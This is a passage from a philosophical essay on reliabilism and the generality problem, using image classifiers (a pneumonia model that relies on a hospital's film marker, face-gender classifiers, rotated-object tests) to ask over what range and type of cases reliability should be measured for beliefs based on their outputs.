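| Five image classifiers, on average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People who saw the picture for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |

We can't compare these figures directly with Alcorn's 3%, because choosing between two names is much easier than choosing among 1,000. On the other hand, Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong. EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses, while Inception-v3 failed on 97%, though the objects and their distances from the camera differed.

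Classifiers have also improved on the difficult photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected. The best network they tested scored 28.2%. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from Meta averaged 86.6% over six sets of test images, including this one. If the model had scored only 28.2% on these photographs, it would have needed to average 98.3% on the other five sets. An intermediate version scored only 83.3% and 77.8% on two of those five, so the final model must have scored far higher than 28.2% on the photographs.

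The trend is similar in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026). Models from before the multimodal era misidentified objects significantly more often in a harder set of pictures than in everyday photographs, and the errors became rarer over time.

Researchers can still construct tests on which current models do much worse than on ordinary ones. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on visual puzzles, such as jigsaws and folding tasks, from a standard set and a set with a different distribution. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of the others, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. These puzzles test reasoning about shapes more than recognition, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) gives more direct evidence, using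 pictures of objects in unusual combinations. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a small open model, named 19% of the objects correctly, and larger models also had trouble.

In 2019 there was good evidence that nearly every image classifier failed on a large set of realistic inputs, but there is now much less evidence of this for the best models. The claim probably still holds for many small classifiers that developers train on a single source of images, as the makers of the marker model did. Buijsman's argument needs the claim only for all possible inputs, where it is secure. Against a reliabilist who counts only plausible inputs, the argument's success depends on the program and the year.

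### Are any of these beliefs justified?

A sceptic about classifiers could accept everything said about their failures and still deny that any beliefs based on them are justified. Buijsman argues that some are, by pointing out how well the programs do. Computer vision works well enough on motorways for self-driving cars to use it, and a simple model can beat people at predicting the prices of houses like those it was trained on. The sceptic can agree that it is often sensible to act on such outputs. But she denies that success in a limited setting is enough for justification, so these examples will not persuade her.

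Buijsman could appeal to clear cases instead, as Goldman did when he began with beliefs that everyone counts as justified or unjustified. But he needs a belief that is clearly justified even though the classifier behind it fails over a wide range of inputs. A doctor's belief based on the lung model seems clearly justified, but that model also does well on the doubled films, so someone who measures reliability over the wide range can also count the belief as justified. The marker model fails on those films, but it isn't clear that beliefs based on it are justified even at hospital A.

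A better case for Buijsman is a person who trusts Inception-v3 about an ordinary photograph of an upright school bus. Most of us would probably call that belief justified, for the same reason that Alston called a thermometer reliable even though it would fail on the sun. The sceptic would have to explain why the classifier's errors about overturned buses matter in this case.

She might also have to give up some beliefs that people form by sight. In an experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds were right about 90.2% of upright objects and 69.8% of rotated ones. If poor results on rotated objects undermine a classifier's outputs about upright ones, they should also undermine what we believe after a brief glimpse of an upright chair. This is a strong reply to anyone who counts all possible inputs, since human sight would fail that test too, but it is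 weaker against someone who counts only plausible ones. With unlimited time, people were right about 98.9% of the rotated objects, and they do well on the misleading photographs. The sceptic can therefore accept beliefs formed by ordinary careful looking and reject only those formed from brief glimpses, along with the outputs of the 2019 classifiers.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The claim that classifiers fail on most inputs is easy to confuse with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Wolpert proved that every learning procedure has the same accuracy on inputs outside its training set when we average over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

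For example, suppose a program has learned from some labelled films and must classify two new ones as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". There are four possible labellings of the pair. If the program outputs "pneumonia" for both, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Its average accuracy is 50%. Any other pair of outputs has the same average, so no way of learning from the earlier films could improve on it.

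But each patient either has pneumonia or does not, so only one of the four labellings is true. A reliabilist wants to know how often a program is right under the true labelling, and so averages over inputs, not labellings. If both patients are ill, the program is right about both films, and it doesn't matter that it would have been wrong had they been healthy. The theorem is therefore compatible with a classifier that is right about every plausible input, and does not support Buijsman's argument.

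Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a related version, on which every learning procedure has some distribution of labelled examples from which it will probably learn a bad classifier. They conclude that every procedure needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. If a training set contained only films on which the marker and the disease agree, a procedure could not learn from the data which of the two to follow. Its inductive bias would have to settle the choice, and films from elsewhere would show whether that bias was a good one.

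### What "plausible" adds

Limiting the range to plausible inputs excludes static, which would be the easiest way to make every classifier count as unreliable. To decide which other inputs to exclude, we could use Freiesleben and Grote's 2023 account of robustness. As Grote and colleagues describe it, robustness involves a target, such as a model, and a modifier, such as the distribution of cases people use the model on. The target is robust if its performance stays relatively stable when the modifier changes. Only changes that we can reasonably expect in the context count, and how much accuracy the model may lose depends on how serious errors would be there.

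If only hospital A will ever use a program, the changes that count might be a new group of patients or a replacement machine, but if its maker sells it to hospitals across the country, they include a move to hospital B. The marker model's accuracy falls by 35 points there, and few hospitals would accept such a loss when a missed pneumonia can kill. That is a sensible reason to count hospital B's films even before anyone there buys the program.

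Robustness, however, measures how stable a model's accuracy is, not how high it is. A program that output "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" at random would be right about half the time at every hospital, so it would be perfectly robust but unreliable. To get a reliability figure, a reliabilist has to decide how much each kind of case that the account admits should count. Suppose the plausible inputs are films like hospital A's, films like hospital B's, and films on which the marker is independent of the disease and half the patients are ill. The marker model's accuracy on these groups is 95%, 60% and 50%.

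| Weights for the three groups | Marker model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 68% | 90% |
| 90%, 5% and 5% | 91% | 90% |
| Only the group with the lowest accuracy | 50% | 90% |

If a justified belief must come from a process that is right at least 90% of the time, whether the marker model qualifies depends on how we weight the groups of films, even after we agree on which films are plausible. Counting only the worst group avoids the weights, but the result then depends on the most unusual group we admit. Suppose a hospital prints the marker on a film once a radiologist has found the patient healthy. The marker model would be wrong about every film there, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. The lung model's accuracy would also fall sharply if we admitted films too dark to show the lungs.

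The measure also depends on whose expectations count. A developer who has never heard of hospitals like B cannot reasonably expect the program to be used in one, but a regulator who has visited many hospitals can. If the developer's expectations count, the marker model is rated more reliable because its developer knows less, and the rating changes when someone tells the developer about hospital B. Olsson's rule had a similar defect.

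A more basic problem for a reliabilist is the word "reasonably". To expect something reasonably is, more or less, to be justified in expecting it. If we use reasonable expectation to choose the cases, and reliability on those cases to decide whether a belief is justified, we explain justification in terms of itself. Conee and Feldman ruled this out by requiring a solution to remain true to reliabilism. This isn't a fault in Freiesleben and Grote's account, because they were explaining robustness, not justification. A reliabilist who borrows it must replace "reasonably" with something like a frequency, for example by counting every kind of film that makes up at least one in a thousand films at some hospital. She would then have to explain why the cutoff is one in a thousand rather than one in ten thousand, and whether "some hospital" includes hospitals not yet built.

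## Dividing the cases more finely

Even if everyone agrees on which films count, a doctor may say that her patient is atypical and ask how often the program is right about patients like him. The program's accuracy in a smaller group can differ greatly from its accuracy over all the films, so a reliabilist needs a rule for when to divide the cases and when to stop.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

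A model that relies on chest drains finds most collapsed lungs but misses the untreated ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the size of this effect in a network that followed a well-known 2017 design and was trained on a public collection of chest films. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. A radiologist then recorded which test films showed a drain, and the researchers scored the two groups separately.

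| Films with a collapsed lung | Share of these films | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | not given |

(If all three comparisons had used the same films without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The comparisons were therefore probably not quite alike, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large in any case.)

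A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the row for films without a drain matters most to a doctor whose patient has just arrived with chest pain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. The label "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case, and a good average can hide a kind on which the network does badly. They describe three ways to look for such kinds. Experts can list the important ones in advance and label the test films accordingly, but they may leave one out. An auditor can look through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare one. Or a computer can cluster the films by the network's internal representations, and people can then inspect the clusters with the most errors. This worked for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the films in the high-error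 cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It did not work on a collection of limb X-rays, where the clusters barely separated the known kinds of case.

Earlier work had found that classifiers detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that this gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers gave men and women equal shares of films with drains. Dividing the films only by sex would have shown a real difference but missed much of its cause. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that recent models that take both images and text do well on average but very poorly on particular findings. The study tested every group of patients on the same mix of diseases, because a difference between groups may only reflect a different mix. *Revealing Hidden Failure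 Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to groups that hospitals do not record, such as films taken in a slightly different way. Clustering may not reveal these groups either, since training encourages a network to ignore such differences in its internal representation.

Each division also leaves fewer films in each group to measure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that another network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Hoeffding's margin for 38 cases is about 22 percentage points. Dividing hospital A's 1,000 test films by ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 groups, most of them empty or containing a single film.

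### Beebe's rule

In 2004, James Beebe proposed a rule that keeps dividing a type as long as the division affects reliability. Dutant and Olsson explain in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) that the rule works in two steps.

Beebe's first step draws on David Marr, a neuroscientist who held that we can study any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Beebe requires that all tokens of a type solve the same problem by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities, though the physical material may vary. This excludes "seeing" as a type, because it covers many procedures, but it doesn't exclude "identifying a maple by this procedure on a Wednesday".

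The second step is meant to remove the Wednesdays. Let T be a type and F a feature that some of its tokens have. F is statistically relevant if

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

A type is homogeneous if no feature divides it into subtypes that differ in reliability. The relevant type for a token is the broadest homogeneous type it belongs to. For example, beliefs formed by sight are more reliable in good light and when the object is close, so we divide by both features. We stop when no other feature, such as the day of the week, makes a further difference.

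The rule is principled, because probabilities determine where to divide, and it uses no words of approval such as "adequate" or "right". It also seems to avoid both of Feldman's dangers. We can't stop at a type so broad that it mixes good and bad beliefs, and we have no reason to keep dividing until a type covers only a single case.

We can try the rule on the marker model by counting the program as part of the process, so that all its outputs come from one procedure.

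| Films | Division | Marker model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | With the marker; without it | 95%; 95% |
| Hospital A | With pneumonia; without it | 95%; 95% |
| Hospital A | Both marker and pneumonia, or neither | 100% |
| Hospital A | Only one of the two | 0% |
| Both hospitals | Hospital A; hospital B | 95%; 60% |

The last row shows why the rule is attractive. The rate for both hospitals together is 77.5%, so the hospital is a relevant feature, and the rule assigns different types to the doctors at A and B. The rules of Comesaña, Olsson and Lyons did not separate these doctors without relying on the range of evaluation.

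Someone who divided hospital A's films by marker alone or by disease alone would find no difference in the model's accuracy, and would stop at 95%. But Beebe requires a type that is actually homogeneous, whether or not anyone has checked. Dividing by marker and disease together gives groups in which the model is always right or always wrong. The broadest homogeneous type for a correct output is then the 950 films on which marker and disease agree, and its reliability is 100%. This reliability is trivial, because these are exactly the films the model gets right.

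### Why reliability collapses into truth

Dutant and Olsson prove that this happens in general. Their argument starts from any token that produced a true belief:

1. Suppose that Beebe's rule selects type T for this token. T is then homogeneous.
2. Let T+ be the tokens of T that produced true beliefs. They solve the same problem by the same procedure as the rest of T, so T+ passes the first step of the rule. Its rate is 100%.
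3. If T's rate were below 100%, belonging to T+ would change the probability of a true belief, and T would not be homogeneous.
4. So T's rate is 100%.

By the same argument, the type for a false belief has a rate of 0%. So the rule either selects no type at all or makes every true belief perfectly reliable and every false one perfectly unreliable. In the second case, a man who believes by wishful thinking that he will recover, and does recover, would have a perfectly justified belief.

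We would still have to divide Hospital A's 95% type even if we divided types only when doing so moved the rate across the 90% that we require for justification. The type contains 50 false beliefs, and as a group they have a rate of 0%. More generally, under this rule a true belief can only have a type that meets the standard, and a false belief can only have one that fails it. Requiring a minimum difference in rate doesn't help either if the minimum is less than 50 percentage points. The true beliefs in a type have a rate of 100%, which differs from the type's rate by at least 50 points if that rate is 50% or less. If the type's rate is higher, the false beliefs differ from it by more than 50 points.

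The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose theory of probability Beebe had adapted, offers a better repair. Salmon allowed a division only if we can make it without reference to the outcome, a condition that excludes T+. For example, when we ask how often someone draws a red ball from an urn, we may consider every third draw separately, but not every draw of a red ball.

Dutant and Olsson answer with a careless version of Smith, who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is usually right when there are maples nearby. Whether maples are nearby is settled before she forms her belief, and we can describe it without mentioning whether she is right. But if we divide the cases this way, her careless method has a high rate of true beliefs when maples are nearby, so her belief in those cases counts as justified.

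The marker model raises the same difficulty. Whether a patient has pneumonia and whether the film carries the marker are both settled before the program runs. Neither description mentions the program's success, but together they determine it. Since a trained model is a fixed program, its success rate is always 100% or 0% once we take account of everything settled beforehand. Dutant and Olsson conclude that Salmon's approach yields the probability that a particular belief is true in its particular circumstances. This is worth knowing, but it can be high when a bad method is used in favourable circumstances, so it doesn't measure justification.

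They also consider allowing only natural kinds, the classes that appear in scientific laws. This might exclude "near a maple", but Conee and Feldman's objection to Alston applies here too, because a process belongs to natural kinds in several sciences. A class that combines kinds from two sciences need not be a kind in either.

Dutant and Olsson further object that there may be no single broadest type. Suppose a program is right about every film except old films from machine 2. A recent film from machine 1 belongs to "recent films" and to "films from machine 1". Both types have a rate of 100%, and neither contains the other. This objection is less damaging than the collapse, because the choice between such types doesn't affect the rate. A homogeneous type has the same rate as each of its subtypes, so two homogeneous types that share a token must have the same rate, as long as their overlap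 counts as a subtype of both.

### Kampa's repair and a reply

Kampa accepts the proof and responds by restricting how types can be divided. Under his rule, a subtype counts only if it solves a narrower problem than the larger type, uses a narrower procedure or runs on a narrower kind of system. He imagines a type with five tokens, three of which produced true beliefs. Beebe's rule would split the tokens by whether their beliefs were true, giving rates of 100% and 0%. But if all five tokens solved the same problem in the same way, Kampa does not divide them, and the rate for each is 60%. His rule also excludes divisions by date or place, since these don't narrow the problem, the procedure or the kind of system.

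This seems to exclude too much, since viewing conditions also affect how well justified a belief is. If Smith sees a duck in sunshine and Jones sees one in fog, Smith's belief is better justified, yet both are solving the problem of whether there is a duck. Kampa replies that the inputs help define the problem. On this view, Smith and Jones solve different problems because they receive different visual inputs, so their beliefs belong to different types.

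Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that this leaves reliabilism no better off. Depending on how we interpret Kampa's rule, Tolly holds, it either makes the types far too narrow or fails to clarify what reliabilism implies about our beliefs. The marker model gives an idea of how much depends on the interpretation. The result varies with what we count as an input:

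| What we count as an input | Types | Marker model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any film, without distinction | All 2,000 films | 77.5% |
| The word the doctor reads | "Pneumonia"; "no pneumonia" | 58%; 94% |
| The films of a particular hospital | Hospital A; hospital B | 95%; 60% |
| Any set of films we like | Films the model gets right; films it gets wrong | 100%; 0% |

The hospital reading gives the figures that most of us would want, but Kampa's rule gives no reason to stop dividing the films there. Practically every film is a different image, so the 1,550 films that the model gets right at the two hospitals are as good a set of inputs as the films of hospital A. If any set will do, a prediction again counts as reliable exactly when it is true.

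Kampa could avoid this by counting inputs only as the believer conceives of them, which he suggests for perception. The doctor's input would then be the word on the screen. Across both hospitals, 535 of the 920 "pneumonia" outputs (58%) and 1,015 of the 1,080 "no pneumonia" outputs (94%) are correct. These types are neither trivial nor arbitrary. But a "pneumonia" output is correct 95% of the time at hospital A and 14% at hospital B, so the combined 58% is a poor estimate for either. Only a choice of range can separate the two hospitals, and the repaired rule does not settle that choice.

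### The statistician's version

Statisticians and philosophers of probability have long faced a similar difficulty, the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with William Smith, a 40-year-old American man and heavy smoker who wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. Heavy smokers and 40-year-old American men have different survival rates. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous class, and Beebe took his rule from Salmon.

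But predicting an outcome and assessing a method are different aims. Someone betting on whether careless Smith is right about a tree should take the nearby maples into account, while a reliabilist judging whether Smith's belief is justified should probably ignore them. So a perfect solution to the statistician's problem might still give the wrong verdicts about justification.

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks overcome some instances of the statistician's problem. With traditional methods, if we describe William Smith by many features, few people resemble him, and a model that uses all the features will fit accidents of the sample. If we use few features, we leave out some that matter. A network that classifies images starts from a very narrow class, because each of an image's thousands of pixels is a feature, yet it can fit its training images perfectly and still do well on new ones.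 Buchholz explains this by two tendencies in training. Reducing the error on the training data makes the network use every feature that helps predict the label, and a bias towards simple solutions gives the useless features little or no weight. The network thus finds a class defined by all and only the relevant features.

He limits his claim. Training may get stuck before it reaches the lowest error, and slight changes to an image easily fool some networks. The argument also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

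That assumption matters for shortcuts. Suppose hospital A supplies 10,000 films in the usual proportions, and the lung model's errors are unrelated to the marker. On 700 of these films, the marker is present but the lung model's output is "no pneumonia", and 475 of those patients (68%) are ill. The best guess is therefore still "pneumonia". Likewise, "no pneumonia" remains the best guess when the marker is absent but the lung model's output is "pneumonia". Once we know whether the marker is present, the lung model's output never changes the prediction. By Buchholz's standard, a class is good enough when no further feature would change the predicted value, so the marker alone defines a suitable class at hospital A. This doesn't refute Buchholz, since hospital B has a different distribution, but it shows that a network can solve the statistician's problem on its own data by relying on a shortcut.

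### Consistency on many groups at once

Roth and Tolbert (2025) reject Buchholz's claim in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. They point out that equally accurate networks often disagree about individual cases, which would be surprising if each had found the right class. The marker and lung models disagree on 1,400 of hospital A's 10,000 films, though they are not quite equally accurate.

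Roth and Tolbert think that no amount of data settles the right probability for one person, but that data can do more for a model that makes many predictions. A model that outputs a probability of illness for each patient is consistent on a group if its average output for the group is close to the share of the group that turns out to be ill. They recommend multicalibration, a method that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, to make a model consistent on every group in a chosen list.

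Suppose a model outputs 30% for 200 patients, and 60 of them have pneumonia. The output matches the overall rate, but 40 of the 100 men are ill and only 20 of the 100 women. If the list includes men and women, we change the outputs to 40% for men and 20% for women. We then check the other groups on the list, such as smokers and people over 65, and correct the outputs wherever they are off. The groups may overlap. Each correction lowers the average squared difference between the outputs and the outcomes (here from 0.21 to 0.20), which can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop.

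The result resembles Beebe's homogeneity, but only for the groups on the list. If the list also separates patients by the model's output, then among patients with an output of 40%, about 40% are ill in every listed group that is large enough to measure. Men and smokers then give the same figure, so we don't have to choose between them. T+ is not on the list, since nobody can tell which outputs are correct before knowing the diagnoses, so reliability doesn't reduce to truth. Roth and Tolbert note the similarity to Salmon's theory, and add that no finite amount of data could verify homogeneity in his sense, because it covers every possible division.

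### When nobody tests the cue

Suppose the marker model outputs 95% for a film with the marker and 5% for a film without it. At hospital A, these outputs match the shares of patients in each group who have pneumonia. If the marker predicts pneumonia equally well for men and women, young and old, the model is consistent on all these groups. It stays consistent at hospital A if we add "films with the marker" to the list, since 95% of those patients have pneumonia.

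Only data from elsewhere can expose a model's reliance on the marker. Suppose the developers pool the films from both hospitals but list only age and sex groups for testing. A model that uses only the marker would then output 58% for films with the marker and 6% for the others, and it could pass every test on the list. But at hospital B, only 14% of the patients with the marker are ill. The developers would discover this if they added the hospitals to the list.

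Roth and Tolbert have a remedy for developers who don't think to list the hospitals. If two models give very different probabilities for the same patients, at least one of them must be wrong on average for that group. The developers can add the group to the list and use it to correct the models. Comparing the marker model with the lung model on the pooled films will uncover many of the marker model's mistakes at hospital B, even though nobody has listed the marker or the hospitals.

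The same procedure has a very different effect when it uses only films from hospital A. Suppose the lung model outputs 90% when the lungs look affected and 10% when they look clear. For the 700 patients who have the marker and clear-looking lungs, the marker model outputs 95% and the lung model 10%. But 68% of these patients are ill, so the correction sets both outputs to 68%. It sets both to 32% for the 700 patients with no marker and affected-looking lungs. Both models are now more accurate about hospital A's patients, but the lung model's output exceeds 50% exactly when the marker is present. A doctor who reads anything above 50% as "pneumonia" is in effect using the marker model, and her program's accuracy at hospital B has fallen from 90% to 60%.

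Multicalibration therefore doesn't protect a reliabilist against a cue that works throughout the data. It can still improve the verdicts at hospital A. Take the original 1,000 films and divide them by whether the lungs and the marker point the same way:

| Hospital A's films | Number | Marker model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lung model and marker model agree | 860 | 855 (99.4%) |
| They disagree | 140 | 95 (68%) |

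If justification requires 90% reliability, a doctor's belief based on the marker model is justified when the appearance of the lungs supports it and unjustified when it doesn't. This is more sensible than counting the belief as 95% reliable for every patient, and it uses only features that someone could check before the diagnosis. But it works only if the list includes the appearance of the lungs. If the developers listed only age and sex, every belief that the doctor bases on the marker model at hospital A still counts as 95% reliable, even when the patient's lungs look clear.

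## Measuring reliability on cases similar to the one at hand

Multicalibration requires a list of groups drawn up in advance. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, instead builds the range around a single case. Suppose a doctor at hospital A believes that a patient has pneumonia because the marker model's output for his film was "pneumonia". Buijsman keeps her process type broad (believing this program's output), but he rejects measuring reliability over all possible inputs and counts only the cases that resemble hers. In these cases, the program's output or the correct answer is "pneumonia" or something similar, and the film is close to her patient's. The program must have a high success rate on these cases, and its success must not be an accident.

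Lyons considers a process that yields mostly true beliefs beside some rocks but not a few feet away. He asks whether it is reliable beside the rocks, and sees no obvious general answer. Buijsman measures the distance between inputs rather than between places, so failures a few feet away count against the process only if the inputs there resemble the one at hand.

### Barns and barn fronts

Restricting the range to similar cases risks counting a process as reliable when it works only by local luck. Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, argue for a very wide range instead. In one of their cases, as Buijsman retells it, Athena and Fortuna are in an area full of fake barn fronts, where the yellow buildings, and only those, are real barns. Athena has long experience of barns but mistakes many of the fronts for real ones. Her beliefs are often false here, yet they seem justified.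 Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She is always right in this area, but her beliefs seem unjustified.

Henderson and Horgan conclude that justification requires transglobal reliability, which is reliability across a wide range of environments compatible with a believer's experience. In *Risk sensitive animal knowledge* (2013), they add that a competent perceiver's training also makes her automatically sensitive to signs of risk. The marker model lacks both transglobal reliability and this sensitivity, because it does badly wherever the marker has no link with pneumonia, and it is a fixed program that cannot respond to a warning that the X-ray machines have changed.

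The philosopher Peter Graham instead thinks that Fortuna is merely lucky. In *Against Inferential Reliabilism* (2014), he explains this kind of luck with Norman, a boy who acquires by a random mutation a faculty that gives him true beliefs about where the American president is. Nearly everyone judges these beliefs unjustified, although the faculty is reliable. Graham thinks they are unjustified because the faculty's reliability plays no part in explaining why Norman has it. Human eyesight, by contrast, persists partly because it gave our ancestors true beliefs that helped them survive. Similarly, a learner using trial and error keeps the methods that work. A process is non-accidentally reliable if it exists, or persists, partly because it is reliable.

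Graham's requirement is easier to meet than transglobal reliability. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak alone, a method that would fail in many possible environments but has worked well in their own. Buijsman adopts the requirement and uses such birds as examples of local reliability that deserves credit.

He does not adopt the range that goes with it. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, holds that a process must be reliable in normal conditions, meaning those in which it acquired its function. For a classifier, these might be the conditions represented in its training data, but developers can easily leave ordinary cases out of those data. They might instead be the conditions the designers had in mind, but designers can hope for too much or too little. The language model GPT-3 can do many tasks that its makers probably did not plan for, and Buijsman thinks this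 should not make beliefs based on its output unjustified.

Lyons's example of the person who multiplies by adding shows that a range can also be too small. If we count only 2 × 2, the method is perfectly reliable. Buijsman replies that a range must have some minimum size and that nobody may choose it by looking at which answers are right. If we count the nine problems in which each number is 1, 2 or 3, the method gets only 2 × 2 right, a rate of 11%. Any reasonable measure of distance between problems would put some of those neighbours in the range.

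### Faces that resemble this one

Buijsman's main example is a program that classifies the gender of a face. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three such commercial programs. The programs correctly classified roughly 99% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them correctly classified only 65.3% of darker-skinned women, compared with 50% for random guessing. The largest gap between two groups for a single program was 34.4 percentage points.

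If a program with these two rates served equal numbers of people from both groups, its overall accuracy would be about 82%. That falls short of a 90% standard, so it would count against a belief about a lighter-skinned man even though that belief is almost certain to be true. Limiting the range to normal faces doesn't help, because nearly all the faces on which the program fails are normal. Buijsman proposes counting mainly faces that look like the one in the picture, so that the belief about the man is justified and a belief about a darker-skinned woman is not. He thinks the program's success with the man is no accident, because the developers trained it mostly on such faces.

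The 2018 figures are out of date. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported in 2019 that all three companies had released new versions, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. Buijsman's argument doesn't depend on how current products perform, because it requires only that a program with such a gap be possible.

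Unlike dividing people into groups, his proposal doesn't require anyone to decide where lighter skin ends and darker skin begins. A face in between is close to some faces of both kinds, so its range includes both.

### Counting cases with the same content

Buijsman thinks it is not enough to measure reliability on similar inputs, because a program can be good at recognising one thing and bad at another. He cites a study by Alexander Wong and colleagues, who found that image classifiers were good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers but particularly bad at screens and printers. When a program's output is "hammer", we want to know how well it detects hammers. So he counts the pictures the program labels "hammer" and the pictures of hammers it misses.

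For a belief that a patient has pneumonia, the resulting rate is

true positives / (true positives + false alarms + missed cases).

Healthy patients whom the program correctly calls healthy drop out. At hospital A, the marker model's output is "pneumonia" for 500 films, and it misses 25 patients who have the disease, so 525 films count and it is right about 475 of them. Here are the rates for both beliefs a doctor might form, before we apply any restriction on the input:

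| Belief | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia", marker model | 475 of 525 (90%) | 60 of 460 (13%) |
| "Pneumonia", lung model | 450 of 550 (82%) | 90 of 190 (47%) |
| "No pneumonia", marker model | 475 of 525 (90%) | 540 of 940 (57%) |
| "No pneumonia", lung model | 450 of 550 (82%) | 810 of 910 (89%) |

If justification requires a rate of 90%, the marker model just passes at hospital A and the lung model fails, although the lung model's accuracy there is exactly 90%. This measure is stricter than accuracy because it counts every error but leaves out many of the successes. It does not reveal the marker model's reliance on the marker at hospital A, where that model makes fewer errors of both kinds than the lung model. At hospital B, the lung model ranks higher on both this measure and accuracy.

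Buijsman includes missed cases so that a process can't score well just by responding to a narrow cue. Outside the area with the fake fronts, Fortuna would overlook every barn that isn't yellow, and those misses would lower her score. Similarly, if only patients with collapsed lungs have chest drains, a program that detects collapsed lungs only by the drain is correct in every positive output, but the untreated patients it misses bring its rate down to 80%.

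Yet counting missed cases against a positive belief is strange. Suppose a cautious program at hospital A outputs "pneumonia" for only the 50 clearest of the 500 patients who have it, and is right every time. It detects only 10% of the pneumonia patients, so by that measure a doctor who believes one of those outputs would be unjustified, even though such beliefs are never false. The program's caution should instead count against beliefs based on its "no pneumonia" outputs, 450 of which are wrong. For the positive beliefs, Goldman's original idea that a good process mostly produces true beliefs gives a more sensible result.

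Counting correct answers that the program missed also lowers the rate for "no pneumonia" at hospital B. The marker model's "no pneumonia" outputs there are right 93% of the time, but their rate on Buijsman's measure is 57%, because the 360 healthy patients the model classified as ill count as misses. A reliabilist could count only the cases with the same output, but that gives the same rates as Comesaña's rule and removes the protection against narrow cues.

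### How close is a film without the marker?

Any restriction to similar inputs needs a measure of similarity. Buijsman doesn't commit himself to one, but he gives as an example a measure that Sandra Wachter and colleagues used in 2017. For two inputs x and x′, we take the difference in each variable k, divide it by how much that variable usually varies, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

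MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k. To find it, we take the median of k in some set of data, work out how far each case lies from that median, and take the median of those differences. Suppose two patients differ by 5 years in age and 1 °C in temperature, and the median absolute deviations are 10 years and 0.5 °C. The distance between the patients is 5/10 + 1/0.5 = 2.5, of which temperature contributes 2. If we didn't divide by the median absolute deviations, age would make up most of the distance merely because of the units.

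Researchers usually use such measures to find the nearest input that would have received a different output. For a refused loan application, this is the most similar application that would have been accepted. For a film with the marker, the nearest input that the marker model would classify differently is likely to be the same film without the marker.

A patient's film and the same film with the marker painted out are extremely close when compared pixel by pixel. Suppose a film has 1,000 × 1,000 pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the marker is a white square of 30 × 30 pixels on a black background. The pixel differences between the two versions add up to 900. If another patient's film differs by an average of only 0.1 per pixel, the differences add up to 100,000. So a range wide enough to include any other patient's film also includes this patient's film with the marker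 painted out.

Dividing by the median absolute deviation can reverse this. Of the 2,000 films from both hospitals, 920 carry the marker. The pixels where it would appear are black on more than half the films, so their median absolute deviation is zero and the division is undefined. Adding a small constant to the divisor avoids this problem, but the size of the constant then determines whether the film without the marker is near or far.

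A great deal depends on the answer. Take a doctor at hospital A whose patient's film carries the marker. Suppose that the hospital's other films with the marker count as close, and that the lung model's errors are unrelated to the marker. We apply the content restriction as well:

| Range for the belief "pneumonia" | Marker model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 films with the marker | 475 of 500 (95%) | about 90% |
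| The same films, plus a copy of each without the marker | 475 of 975 (49%) | about 90% |

The marker model outputs "no pneumonia" for every copy. This is wrong for 475 copies, which count as missed cases, while the 25 copies from healthy patients are excluded. Whether the doctor's belief is justified therefore depends on a choice about a few hundred pixels.

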